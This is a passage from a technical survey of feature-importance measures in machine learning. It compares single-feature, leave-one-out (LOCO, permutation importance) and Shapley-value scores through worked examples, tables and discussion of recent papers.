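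Conditional removal can credit a feature that the model never reads, as it did with body mass index in the mortality model. In a single-feature ranking, such a feature can even come ahead of ones that the model uses. Take the model f = x1 + 0.2·x3, where x1 and x3 are independent fair bits. A third column, x2, matches x1 90% of the time and is unrelated to x3. The model never reads x2. Its average output is 0.6, and at the input (1, 1, 1) the single-feature scores are:

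| Feature | Used by the model | Conditional removal | Interventional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 | no | 0.4 | 0 |
| x3 | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With conditional removal, x2 scores four times as much as x3, which the model does use. The reason is that x1 is 1 in 90% of the rows where x2 is 1, so knowing x2 raises the expected output from 0.6 to 1.0. The empty coalition is where a proxy does best, because none of the features it stands in for are present. Once x1 is present, x2 adds nothing. (For normally distributed features in a linear model, there is an exact formula for this credit.)

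### Nearly empty inputs

Interventional removal and fixed baselines avoid crediting unused proxies, but they require running the model on artificial inputs. With a fixed baseline, these inputs are most artificial when few features are present. To score one patch of a photograph against a black baseline, the analyst compares the output for an image that is black except for that patch with the output for an entirely black image. The training data for a classifier of ordinary photographs probably included nothing like either image, so the difference may reflect how the classifier happens to respond to black images.

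With only one feature present, interventional removal is less extreme if the analyst copies all the absent values from the same real row, because the input is then a real row with one value changed. A leave-one-out score also changes one value in a real row, so the inputs for the two measures are about equally artificial, and the most artificial mixtures occur at middle coalition sizes. With k of d features present, k × (d−k) pairs of features have values from different rows. For 20 features, that is 19 pairs when one feature is present and 100 when ten are. Other methods, including one called QII in the survey by Covert and colleagues, draw each absent feature separately. This also breaks the relationships among the absent features, so single-feature inputs become almost wholly artificial.

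Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure missingness bias, the distortion that masking causes in a model's predictions, on medical images, text and tables. They compare how often a model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies are the same. One of their models correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but predicted "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image and left the tumour visible. They found that the bias was strongly correlated with the share of features removed, which matters for single-feature measures because they remove all features but one.

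Some of that correlation would appear even with an ideal model. Suppose a model predicts a tumour in 60% of complete scans, and that this is the true rate. With no features, an ideal model would give every patient a 60% chance of a tumour, so it would always predict "tumour". The measure counts predicted classes and ignores probabilities, so it would report a divergence of ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 even without any distortion. The brain scan shows distortion more convincingly because the image still contained the evidence for the correct answer.

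*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares two ways of removing words from a language model's input, one of which replaces each removed word with a mask token. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, masking raised the loss of confidence from 0.260 to 0.383 when only the top-ranked words were kept. When the top-ranked words were removed instead, masking lowered the loss from 0.664 to 0.598. The paper attributes both changes to inputs unlike the training data. The change was larger in the test that keeps only the top-ranked words, which is closer to a single-feature score.

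One remedy is to train a surrogate, a second model that accepts incomplete inputs and learns to reproduce the original model's outputs. During training, the analyst hides a random set of features in each example and penalises the surrogate's squared error. The best prediction from the remaining features is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], so a well-trained surrogate carries out conditional removal. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses such surrogates. Surrogates avoid the need to give the original model artificial inputs when computing scores, but they again assign credit to the unused proxy.

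Another option is to train the model itself with missing inputs. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned their models on examples in which they removed each feature with probability 1/2. The remaining bias was only 0.0007 for brain scans, but 0.15 and 0.17 for two sets of medical exam questions. This training scheme also rarely produces the inputs that single-feature measures need. Even with 16 features, about one training example in 3,900 would have at most one feature left. First choosing how many features to keep, with each number equally likely, would fix that.

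Sridhar and colleagues' own method leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its outputs. It often matched or beat retraining, and worked better with a separate correction for each share of missing features. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, has built-in support for missing values, but using it increased the bias on two of the three tabular datasets.

One can also refit a model on each feature alone, which takes little compute because each model has only one input. But a refitted model may not behave like the original. *TopoSHAP* (2026) studied networks that pass information along six kinds of connection, and trained a separate network for each of the 64 subsets of those kinds. Shapley values from these networks had a correlation of only 0.23 with values from masking a single trained network. Some of the disagreement may arise because the two sets of values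 used different data and different measures of performance.

For tabular data, the analyst can use a simpler method, but only for single-feature scores. To estimate E[f(X) | X_i = x_i], they run the model on the dataset's rows and average its outputs over rows with similar values of feature i, as an M-plot does. Every input is real, and they don't need to train a second model. The method doesn't work well for an image patch, because few other images contain a similar patch in the same place.

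### Screening and sufficiency

Single-feature scores suit questions in which the other features are absent or irrelevant. If a clinic can afford only one test, the test with the highest single-feature score is by definition the best choice. Comparing that score with the value of all the tests together shows how much information the clinic gives up. In the earlier example, one of the two tests provides 0.53 of the 0.74 bits available from both, or 72%. A feature suffices alone if v(i alone) is close to v(all features). An auditor can use the same comparison to check whether a postcode alone is enough to predict a lender's decisions.

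Researchers also use single-feature measures to screen for relevant features. Guyon and Elisseeff distinguish between finding every relevant feature and finding a small set that predicts well. Researchers looking for drug targets, for example, rank genes by how well each one distinguishes patients from healthy people. If two genes carry the same signal, they have reason to keep both, since either might turn out to be the better target, whereas someone building a compact predictor would want to drop one.

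Burk and colleagues consider leave-one-covariate-in rarely useful in practice, because it amounts to studying the association between one feature and the target, and better tools exist for that. This is a fair objection to training a flexible model on every column when a correlation or a simple plot would do. The objection is weaker when the goal is to find out how accurate a particular learning algorithm would be with only one column, which a correlation does not measure.

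## Leave-one-out measures: what is lost when a feature goes

A clinic that already runs ten tests and wants to drop one has a different problem from a clinic that can afford only one. It needs to know how much worse its diagnoses would become without each test, given the results of the other nine. This is the leave-one-out score of feature i,

Δ_{d−1}(i) = v(all features) − v(all features except i).

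Scoring all d features takes only d + 1 values of v, one for the full set and one for each set with a single feature missing.

### Four ways to leave a feature out

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion to test whether a classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across each image and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the network's strongest internal feature responded to text on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel.

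A grey square may itself affect the output. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) instead replace the covered patch with plausible content, a method called prediction difference analysis. For each 10-by-10-pixel patch, they drew ten replacements that fitted the surrounding pixels and averaged the resulting class probabilities. The score is the change in the base-2 logarithm of the odds. A fall in probability from 90% to 50% divides the odds by 9 and scores 3.2, while a fall from 99% to 90% divides them by 11 and scores 3.5.

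When the replacement for a patch fits its surroundings, the patch scores highly only if it matters to the prediction and its neighbours do not already reveal its content. When Zintgraf and colleagues instead took replacements from other images, ignoring the surroundings, pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours also scored highly. Removing a single pixel measurably changed the prediction, although they had expected it to have no effect. They still preferred to remove patches, because the signs of the single-pixel scores were hard to interpret.

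The two scores for the bike-rental model's features are called permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced for random forests, is the rise in error after shuffling a column. LOCO is the rise in error after refitting the model without the column. Lei and colleagues named LOCO in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), where they fit the models with and without the column on one half of the data and compare their absolute errors on the other half.

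| Method | What replaces the feature | What the score measures | Refits the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A grey square | Fall in class probability for one image | No |
| Prediction difference | Samples that fit the surrounding pixels | Change in log-odds for one image | No |
| Permutation importance | Values from other rows | Rise in error over a dataset | No |
| LOCO | Nothing | Rise in error over a dataset | Yes |

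### Why refitting changes the answer

Suppose a target equals x1, and a second column, x2, is an exact copy of x1. Both have variance 1. The three models below make the same perfect predictions on every real row, but shuffling gives them very different scores:

| Model | Rise in squared error, x1 shuffled | Rise in squared error, x2 shuffled | LOCO for either column |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
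| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3·x1 − 2·x2 | 18 | 8 | 0 |

Permutation importance depends on how the fitted function divides its weight between the two columns, which the data cannot determine. LOCO does not depend on this division, because a model refitted without one column puts all the weight on the other.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou show in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) that shuffling a column with coefficient β in a linear model raises the mean squared error by 2β² times the column's variance, on average. The factor of 2 appears because the original value and its replacement both vary. If the analyst refits the model without the column, the other coefficients adjust to make up for the part of the column that the remaining features can predict. For example, suppose x1 and x2 each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the target is 5·x1 plus noise. Shuffling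 x1 raises the error by 50 on average. A model refitted without x1 uses 4.5·x2 instead, and its error rises by only 4.75.

Like other interventional removal, shuffling creates impossible rows, where the data do not constrain the model's output. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) consider unrestricted shuffling flawed for this reason. One of their proposed replacements uses knockoffs, artificial columns that imitate the dependence among the real ones.

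Another alternative, conditional permutation importance, replaces the feature's value with one drawn conditionally on the rest of the row. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that half the resulting rise in error equals LOCO, given squared error and the best possible model. In the example with correlation 0.9, the rise is 9.5, half of which is 4.75. The equality may not hold under other losses. Both measures require a second model. LOCO needs a model of the target without the feature, and conditional permutation importance needs a model of the feature given the others.

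If the training procedure selects features, deleting one and refitting may also change which others it selects. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) points out that the two selected sets may then differ by much more than one feature. In that case, LOCO reveals little about how the original model uses the deleted feature.

### Only what nothing else can replace

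Let μ(X) be the best possible prediction of Y from all the features, and μ_{−i}(X) the best one without feature i. With squared error, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define LOCO as

ψ(i) = E[(μ(X) − μ_{−i}(X))²] = E[(Y − μ_{−i}(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²].

The two forms are equal because the error left with all features, Y − μ(X), is uncorrelated with every function of the features. Dividing ψ(i) by the variance of Y gives the loss in R². ψ(i) itself is the total Sobol index of the best prediction, whether or not the features are independent.

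In a linear model with coefficient β_i, the formula becomes

ψ(i) = β_i² × E[(X_i − ν_i)²],

where ν_i is the best prediction of X_i from the other features. The second factor is the part of the feature's variance that the others leave unexplained. A feature with coefficient 5 and variance 1 therefore scores 25 if it is independent of the others, 4.75 if its only link with them is a correlation of 0.9 with one feature, and 0 if it has an exact copy.

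If two features are exact duplicates, each scores zero, however large its coefficient. In the three-feature example, A and B both score zero, although removing both lowers the value from 7 to 1. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) raises this objection to LOCO, which can miss the high value of a group because it tests the members one at a time. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that zero is technically correct, since removing either duplicate alone does not lower the value, but they worry that users will take it to mean that the target does not depend on the feature.

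An analyst who deletes every feature with a zero score would lose both A and B. Deleting only A and recomputing the scores avoids this, because B's score then rises from 0 to 6. Verdinelli and Wasserman also suggest scoring groups. They start with one feature, repeatedly add the remaining feature most correlated with the group, and record LOCO for the whole group at each step. In a simulation with ten features, three of them correlated at 0.95 with one another, the underestimate shrank as the group grew.

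Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, define two kinds of relevance that distinguish A from a useless feature. A feature is strongly relevant if it contains information about the target that all the others together do not. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adds information to some smaller set of features. For an optimal classifier with cross-entropy loss and conditional removal, the leave-one-out score is positive for exactly the strongly relevant features. With squared error, the score can miss some of these. Du and colleagues prove that LOCO is then zero whenever the feature leaves the expected value of the target unchanged, so a feature that affects only the spread of the target scores zero.

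Single-feature scores do not always find the weakly relevant features that leave-one-out misses. Take four columns of fair bits in which the label is the exclusive-or of x1 and x2, x3 is a copy of x2, and x4 is unrelated to everything. The average contributions, in bits of information about the label, are:

| Feature | Relevance | Δ_0 | Δ_1 | Δ_2 | Δ_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | Strong | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
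| x2 | Weak | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| x3 | Weak | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| x4 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leave-one-out measure shows that x1 is necessary. But x2 scores zero alone because it needs x1, and zero in the full set because x3 can replace it. x4 also scores zero in both cases, so only the middle coalition sizes show that x2 carries information.

A leave-one-out score shows whether a feature is necessary when all the others stay available. A hospital needs to know this before it cancels a test, as does a company before it stops paying for a data source. The score doesn't show whether the feature is informative, or whether a particular model relies on it.

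### When leave-one-out scores are Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, state that leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. They rule out equality if even one feature contributes something to a coalition smaller than the set of all other features. Their proof splits that feature's Shapley value into its leave-one-out score, weighted by 1/d, and its contributions to all smaller coalitions. They take the second part to be non-zero and conclude that the Shapley value cannot equal the leave-one-out score.

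That last step does not follow. Setting the Shapley value equal to Δ_{d−1}(i) and rearranging gives

Δ_{d−1}(i) = [Δ_0(i) + Δ_1(i) + … + Δ_{d−2}(i)] / (d−1).

The leave-one-out and Shapley scores agree when a feature's contribution at the largest coalition size equals the mean of its contributions at all smaller sizes. So if the leave-one-out score is not zero, the two can agree only if the feature also contributes at one or more smaller sizes.

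The same paper contains a counterexample. In its treatment of attention flow, a measure of how much information passes through each token of a language model, every token adds a fixed amount to any coalition. Tokens with positive flow meet the paper's condition, yet their leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are equal. The two measures can also be equal when a feature's contribution varies with coalition size. If three features are interchangeable and coalitions of one, two and three are worth 1, 4 and 6, each feature contributes 1, 3 and 2 at successive sizes, and its leave-one-out score and Shapley value are both 2.

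The practical conclusion still holds, because a model with interactions would satisfy this equation for every feature only by coincidence. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also warn against using leave-one-out scores with an all-or-nothing value, such as whether a prediction is correct. If the prediction is correct with every word present, each word can score only 0 or 1, and if it stays correct whichever single word is removed, every word scores 0.

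### The case for LOCO

Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a slightly modified LOCO over the Shapley value for general use, partly because its meaning is clear. A LOCO score of 4.75 means that the mean squared error would rise by 4.75 without the feature. (They also doubt that the axioms behind the Shapley value suit feature importance.)

LOCO also takes much less computation, since it needs one refit per feature. An accurate estimate of the Shapley value requires a number of coalitions proportional to the number of rows, which can mean thousands of refits. For both measures, if the relationship between features and target is smooth enough, small errors in the fitted models affect the score only through their squares, which makes confidence intervals fairly simple to construct.

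Lei and colleagues tested LOCO on simulated data with 200 rows and 500 independent features, only five of which affect the target. They fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, on half the rows. It kept 17 features, including the five relevant ones. They then refitted the lasso without each of the 17 in turn and computed confidence intervals for the median rise in error on the other half. The intervals for the five relevant features were well above zero, while those for the other 12 were around zero. This is good evidence that LOCO can separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, but because the features were independent, we can't tell from this test how well it works when features are redundant.

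The intervals of Lei and colleagues apply to two models that are already fitted. Drawing conclusions about the population is harder when the true score is at or near zero, because the usual normal approximation fails there. Verdinelli and Wasserman know of no interval that is reliable in every case and as narrow as possible. They widen theirs by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of rows. This makes the intervals less sensitive to weak features, which are the ones an analyst is most likely to be unsure about.

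### The price of removing correlation

The modified version that Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend divides LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. In a linear model, this normalised LOCO equals β² at any correlation below 1. With exact duplicates it is 0/0, which is undefined. Near-duplicates magnify errors in LOCO. At a correlation of 0.99, the divisor is about 0.02, so an error of 0.1 in LOCO becomes an error of about 5. In nonlinear models, correlation can still raise or lower the normalised score.

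Decorrelated LOCO is the score that LOCO would give if the feature were independent of the others and the target still depended on all of them in the same way. The computation pairs each value of the feature with the other features' values from every row, and averages the squared change in the prediction when the feature is removed. This amounts to leave-one-out with interventional removal, evaluated on the recombined rows and divided by the feature's variance.

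Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction "a Faustian bargain". With it, an error of 0.1 in the fitted model produces an error on the order of 0.1 in the score, compared with 0.01 for LOCO. One can in principle adjust for this, but doing so requires the density of the feature combinations, which is hardest to estimate when the features are strongly correlated.

Decorrelated LOCO also needs predictions for combinations of feature values that hardly ever occur. In one simulation, the target is 5W plus noise, and another feature equals 3W² plus noise. A row where W is 0 and the other feature is 12 is practically impossible, but the method needs a prediction for it. The resulting score is far too low. LOCO avoids this problem because it uses only real rows.

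Du and colleagues instead convert the features into independent coordinates, compute a leave-one-out score for each coordinate, and pass the scores back to the features according to how strongly each feature varies with each coordinate. Suppose the target is again 5·x1 plus noise, but x1 and x2 are now normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. With the symmetric conversion that the paper uses for normal features, the coordinates score 20 and 5. Feature x1 receives 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17, and x2 receives 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.

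| Feature | LOCO | Disentangled importance | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| x2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The last two columns agree for every linear model with two standardised normal features, whatever the coefficients and the correlation, so for these models the new method is another way to compute the Shapley value.

The paper's simulations used random forests, with 2,000 rows and 100 repetitions. In a ten-feature version of this example, the LOCO score of x1 shrank at a correlation of 0.8, while disentangled importance and the Shapley value attributed importance to both x1 and x2. In a second model, whose target was a sum of two cosines, the Shapley value and the LOCO variants substantially underestimated the importance of both relevant features.

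The new scores depend on the choice of coordinates. For exact duplicates, Du and colleagues use the duplicated feature as a coordinate, and each copy receives the full variance of the signal. With the symmetric conversion, two features whose correlation approaches 1 receive half of that variance each. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a different conversion defines a different quantity. They present the method as a complement to LOCO for describing where a signal appears, and advise against using it to choose a minimal set of features.

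Du and colleagues also applied the method to 611 HIV samples, with 832 features in 14 groups, to explain which viruses resist an antibody called VRC01. The highest-scoring groups described the antibody's binding site, positions that vary with it, and nearby sugar attachments. An earlier analysis had implicated the same biology using a different importance measure. This agreement makes the finding more credible, but it isn't a reason to prefer either measure.

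### Scoring an ensemble

A LOCO score compares two fitted models, so its accuracy depends on theirs. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score's error equals the excess risk of the model without the feature, minus the excess risk of the full model, plus sampling noise. Excess risk is the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible model. If the excess risk is 0.5 for the full model and 0.3 for the model without the feature, the LOCO score is 0.2 too low even with unlimited test data.

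When scores vary between training runs, analysts often train several models and average the scores. Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging the models' predictions instead and scoring the resulting ensemble. For B models whose outputs have correlation r, they calculate that this multiplies the error from imperfect training by r + (1−r)/B. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. The calculation assumes that the models with and without the feature are equally biased, which may not hold if the feature is hard to model.

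The tests of this idea used small neural networks on three synthetic functions, one of them a version of the Ishigami function with correlated inputs. Each dataset had 20 features and 512 rows, and each test ran 100 times. On all three functions, scoring the ensemble made LOCO more accurate and better at separating relevant from irrelevant features. It did the same for SAGE, a Shapley-based measure of how much each feature reduces a model's loss. The difference was negligible for conditional permutation importance, which uses the same model with and without the feature's real values, so much of the model's error cancels.

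Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank health study. An ensemble of ten boosted-tree models explained 62% of the variance, while the individual models averaged 54%. Some of that gap probably comes from the wide range of training settings, which may have made a few of the ten models poor. Leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, and other proteins with known links to obesity had high LOCO scores both in the ensemble and when the individual models' scores were averaged. Two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors stood out more clearly in the ensemble, whereas the error bars of their averaged scores largely overlapped zero.

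Before computing LOCO scores, the researchers reduced 2,922 proteins to the 50 with the strongest individual linear associations with body mass index. This single-feature filter may have discarded proteins that are informative only in combination with others.

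## The Shapley value: equal weight on every size

In the three-feature example, A, B and C are worth 7 together. Their single-feature scores (4, 4 and 1) add up to 9, their leave-one-out scores (0, 0 and 3) add up to 3, and their Shapley values (7/3 each) add up to 7. A measure is called efficient if its scores always add up to the worth of all the features together. A semivalue is any average of the Δ_k(i) that uses the same non-negative weights for every feature, and the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue.

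### Four axioms and one solution

Game theorists usually characterise the Shapley value by four requirements, or axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores of all features add up to v(all features) − v(none) |
| Symmetry | Two features that contribute equally to every coalition get the same score |
| Dummy | A feature that contributes nothing to any coalition scores zero |
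| Additivity | If v is the sum of two value functions, a feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two |

Shapley values are additive, so if a coalition's value for a dataset is the mean of its values for the individual rows, a feature's global score is the mean of its local scores.

Harsanyi dividends give a short proof that only one score satisfies all four axioms. Any value function is a sum of simple games, one per group of features, plus the constant v(none). In each simple game, a coalition is worth the group's dividend if it contains the whole group, and nothing otherwise. Features outside the group are dummies, so they score zero. The group's members are interchangeable, so by symmetry their scores are equal, and by efficiency those scores add up to the dividend. Each member of a group of three, for example, gets a third of it. By additivity, a feature's score in the full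 game is the sum of its shares, which is its Shapley value.

The economist Lloyd Shapley published this result in 1953. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) notes that he also assumed superadditivity, meaning that merging separate coalitions never lowers their total worth, but that the proof does not need this assumption. This matters for machine learning because redundant features such as A and B violate it.

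Other sets of axioms lead to the same formula. Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, keep efficiency and symmetry but replace the other two axioms with monotonicity: if v changes so that none of a feature's marginal contributions falls, its score must not fall either. However, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) stresses that the score is no longer unique if any one of the axioms is dropped.

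### Why efficiency requires equal weights

Every semivalue, including the single-feature and leave-one-out scores, satisfies symmetry, dummy and additivity. Covert and colleagues therefore identify efficiency as the property that distinguishes the Shapley value from the others.

To see how efficiency determines the weights, let V_k be the mean value of all coalitions of size k. In the example, V_0 to V_3 are 0, 3, 6 and 7. At any size k, the average contributions of all d features add up to

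Σ Δ_k(i) = d × (V_{k+1} − V_k).

To derive this, we pick a feature i at random and then a random coalition of k other features. That coalition is equally likely to be any coalition of size k, and adding i makes it equally likely to be any coalition of size k+1. The expected contribution of i is therefore V_{k+1} − V_k, and the sum over all d features is d times that. In the example, the sums are 9, 9 and 3.

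If size k has weight w_k, the scores of all features add up to

d × [w_0(V_1 − V_0) + w_1(V_2 − V_1) + … + w_{d−1}(V_d − V_{d−1})].

Efficiency requires this to equal V_d − V_0 for every value function. In the sum, V_1 has the coefficient d(w_0 − w_1). Since V_1 can take any value while V_0 and V_d stay fixed, this coefficient must be zero, so w_0 = w_1. The same reasoning applies to V_2 through V_{d−1}, so all the weights are equal. The coefficient of V_d, which is d·w_{d−1}, must be 1, so each weight is 1/d.

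With unequal weights, the sum depends on how much partial coalitions are worth. (The Banzhaf value, which weights every coalition equally instead of every size, gives a sum of 7.5 in the example.)

Efficiency has this consequence only for scores that weight coalitions by size alone. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes a much larger family of efficient scores, called the Weber set. If the features arrive in the order A, B, C and each gets credit for the change in v, they score 4, 0 and 3. These add up to 7 because the value after each arrival is also the starting point for the next, so the intermediate values cancel. The same cancellation occurs in every order, so any weighted average over orders is efficient. The Shapley value weights all orders equally. An analyst who knows that one feature causes another might prefer orders in which the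 cause comes first, but the scores would then no longer be symmetric.

### From regression to SHAP

The 1980 measure averages each variable's gain in R² over all orders of entry. This makes it a Shapley value in which v(S) is the R² of a regression on the variables in S. Owen and Prieur call it LMG, after its authors. It divides the full regression's R² among the variables even when they are correlated.

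Later methods kept the weights and changed v. According to the survey by Covert and colleagues, Shapley Net Effects (2001) again fitted separate linear models and measured accuracy over a dataset. IME (2009) explained individual predictions, refitting the model for each coalition. Its 2010 version replaced refitting with an average over uniformly distributed values of the absent features. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which applies the Shapley value to the output of one fitted model for one input, with conditional or interventional removal.

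SHAP scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction. If a model predicts €420,000 for a house and €300,000 on average, the house's scores add up to €120,000. Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this decomposition is the main appeal of SHAP, and that how it averages contributions matters less.

### When scores need to add up

Efficiency is easiest to justify when there is a real amount to divide. Moehle and colleagues consider full attribution essential for explaining an investment portfolio's performance to clients or calculating bonuses. In one of their examples, a benchmark portfolio returned 6.4%. The manager's choice of countries alone would have changed this to 5.2%, and the choice of stocks alone to 9.4%. With both choices, the return was 8.3%, or 1.9 percentage points above the benchmark.

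| Measure | Countries | Stocks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | −1.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | −1.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Shapley value | −1.15 | 3.05 | 1.9 |

The discrepancies here are small. In a larger simulation with seven features, including five return forecasts and a risk limit, Moehle and colleagues found that single-feature scores generally attributed too much and leave-one-out scores too little. They explain that a feature drives the choice of portfolio when it acts alone but makes little difference alongside six others. Complementary features reverse this pattern. In the exclusive-or example, the two bits together raise the output by 1/2, while their single-feature scores add up to 0 and their leave-one-out scores to 1.

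Many users only want to know which features matter most. Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is not essential for them, because multiplying every score by the same positive constant changes the sum but not the order. This is correct, but a multiple of the Shapley value still weights all sizes equally. By the derivation above, so does any semivalue whose scores always add up to a fixed multiple of the total. These users therefore have one less reason to insist on equal weights, but choosing different weights still requires evidence that some sizes are more informative than others.

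In their review, Il Idrissi and colleagues accept efficiency but question the other axioms. They argue that the axioms provide "little theoretical justification" for explaining models, because they concern only how to summarise v and cannot correct a badly chosen v. They still consider efficiency critical because it ties the scores to the quantity the analyst set out to explain. But this supports every efficient score equally, so it is not a reason to choose the Shapley value over the others.

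Efficient scores can also be uninformative. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes a model that multiplies d independent features, each with mean zero. Every incomplete coalition is then worth zero, so all the features have the same Shapley value, whatever their own values, and efficiency sets it to f(x)/d. The single-feature scores are all 0 and the leave-one-out scores are all f(x), so none of the three measures distinguishes the features.

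### Making other scores add up

One can also make single-feature or leave-one-out scores efficient without changing their weights. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, start from two rules in game theory that add the same constant to every score. For single-feature scores, the constant is

[v(all features) − v(none) − Σ Δ_0(i)] / d,

and for leave-one-out scores, Δ_{d−1}(i) replaces Δ_0(i). In the three-feature example, the constants are −2/3 and +4/3:

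| Feature | Single-feature | Shifted | Leave-one-out | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
| B | 4 | 10/3 | 0 | 4/3 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 13/3 |
| Sum | 9 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Both shifted scores are efficient, yet one ranks C last and the other ranks it first. Efficiency therefore cannot settle which ranking is right.

The shift preserves symmetry and additivity but breaks the dummy axiom. Suppose we add a fourth feature that never changes v. The constants become −0.5 and +1, so the useless feature scores −0.5 on the shifted single-feature measure and 1 on the shifted leave-one-out measure, the same as A and B. The shift can also change rankings by absolute size, which Kwon and Zou use. C's shifted single-feature score is now 0.5, so by absolute size it ties with the useless feature.

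Multiplying the scores instead of shifting them would keep every zero at zero, but the multiplier may be negative. Hiraki and colleagues give an example with two features worth −3 and 2 separately and 1 together. The separate values add up to −1, so they must be multiplied by −1 to make them add up to 1, which gives the harmful feature a score of 3 and the helpful one a score of −2. If the scores add up to zero, as they do for the exclusive-or, no multiplier exists.

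Their own method, ESENSC, averages each feature's single-feature and leave-one-out scores, then shares any remaining discrepancy equally among the features with at least one nonzero score. If v contains only pairwise interactions, the result is exactly the Shapley value. This is because a feature's average contribution then changes by the same amount at every step in coalition size, so the mean of the sequence is the midpoint of its first and last terms.

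Since ESENSC satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom, it must violate additivity wherever it differs from the Shapley value. The two differ, for example, when three features add 1 if all three are present and nothing otherwise, while a fourth always adds 1. The fourth feature has a single-feature score, a leave-one-out score and a Shapley value of 1, but ESENSC gives it 0.875. The averages of each feature's single-feature and leave-one-out scores add up to 2.5, but all four features together add only 2, so ESENSC subtracts 0.125 from each average.

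ESENSC can also miss features that matter only at intermediate coalition sizes. In the earlier example with four columns of bits, the label is the exclusive-or of x1 and x2, and x3 is a copy of x2. The Shapley value assigns 2/3 of a bit to x1 and 1/6 each to x2 and x3. ESENSC assigns the whole bit to x1, because x2 and x3 score zero both alone and in the full set.

Hiraki and colleagues report close agreement with exact SHAP scores, in both size and rank, for boosted trees and neural networks that predict California house prices. To test larger inputs, they added columns of random noise to the eight original features, up to a total of 512. The noise columns add no real interactions, so this is a fairly easy test of a method whose errors come from interactions among three or more features.

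### Four cases with a known answer

Verdinelli and Wasserman compare LOCO and the Shapley value in a linear model simple enough to show what each does with duplicates. There are d features with variance 1: the feature of interest, W, and d−1 others. In cases 1 and 2, the target is βW plus noise, so W is relevant. In cases 3 and 4, the target is γ times the sum of the other features, plus noise, so W is irrelevant. The features are independent in cases 1 and 3 and identical in cases 2 and 4. With explained variance as v, W's scores are:

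| Case | Single-feature | LOCO | Normalised LOCO | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relevant, independent | β² | β² | β² | β² |
| 2. Relevant, identical | β² | 0 | β² | β²/d |
| 3. Irrelevant, independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Irrelevant, identical | γ²(d−1)² | 0 | 0 | γ²(d−1)²/d |

For identical features, the normalised LOCO entries are limits as the correlation approaches 1.

A preprint of their paper gives W's Shapley value in case 4 as γ²d², but this cannot be right. Owen and Prieur prove that features that determine each other have equal Shapley values, so all d features would score γ²d², and the scores would add up to more than the explained variance, γ²(d−1)². Dividing that variance equally among the d features gives the value in the table.

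In Case 4, the Shapley value gives an irrelevant feature as much credit as the relevant ones, which looks like a serious problem. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues more generally that non-zero scores for irrelevant features undermine the use of Shapley values in feature selection and scientific discovery.

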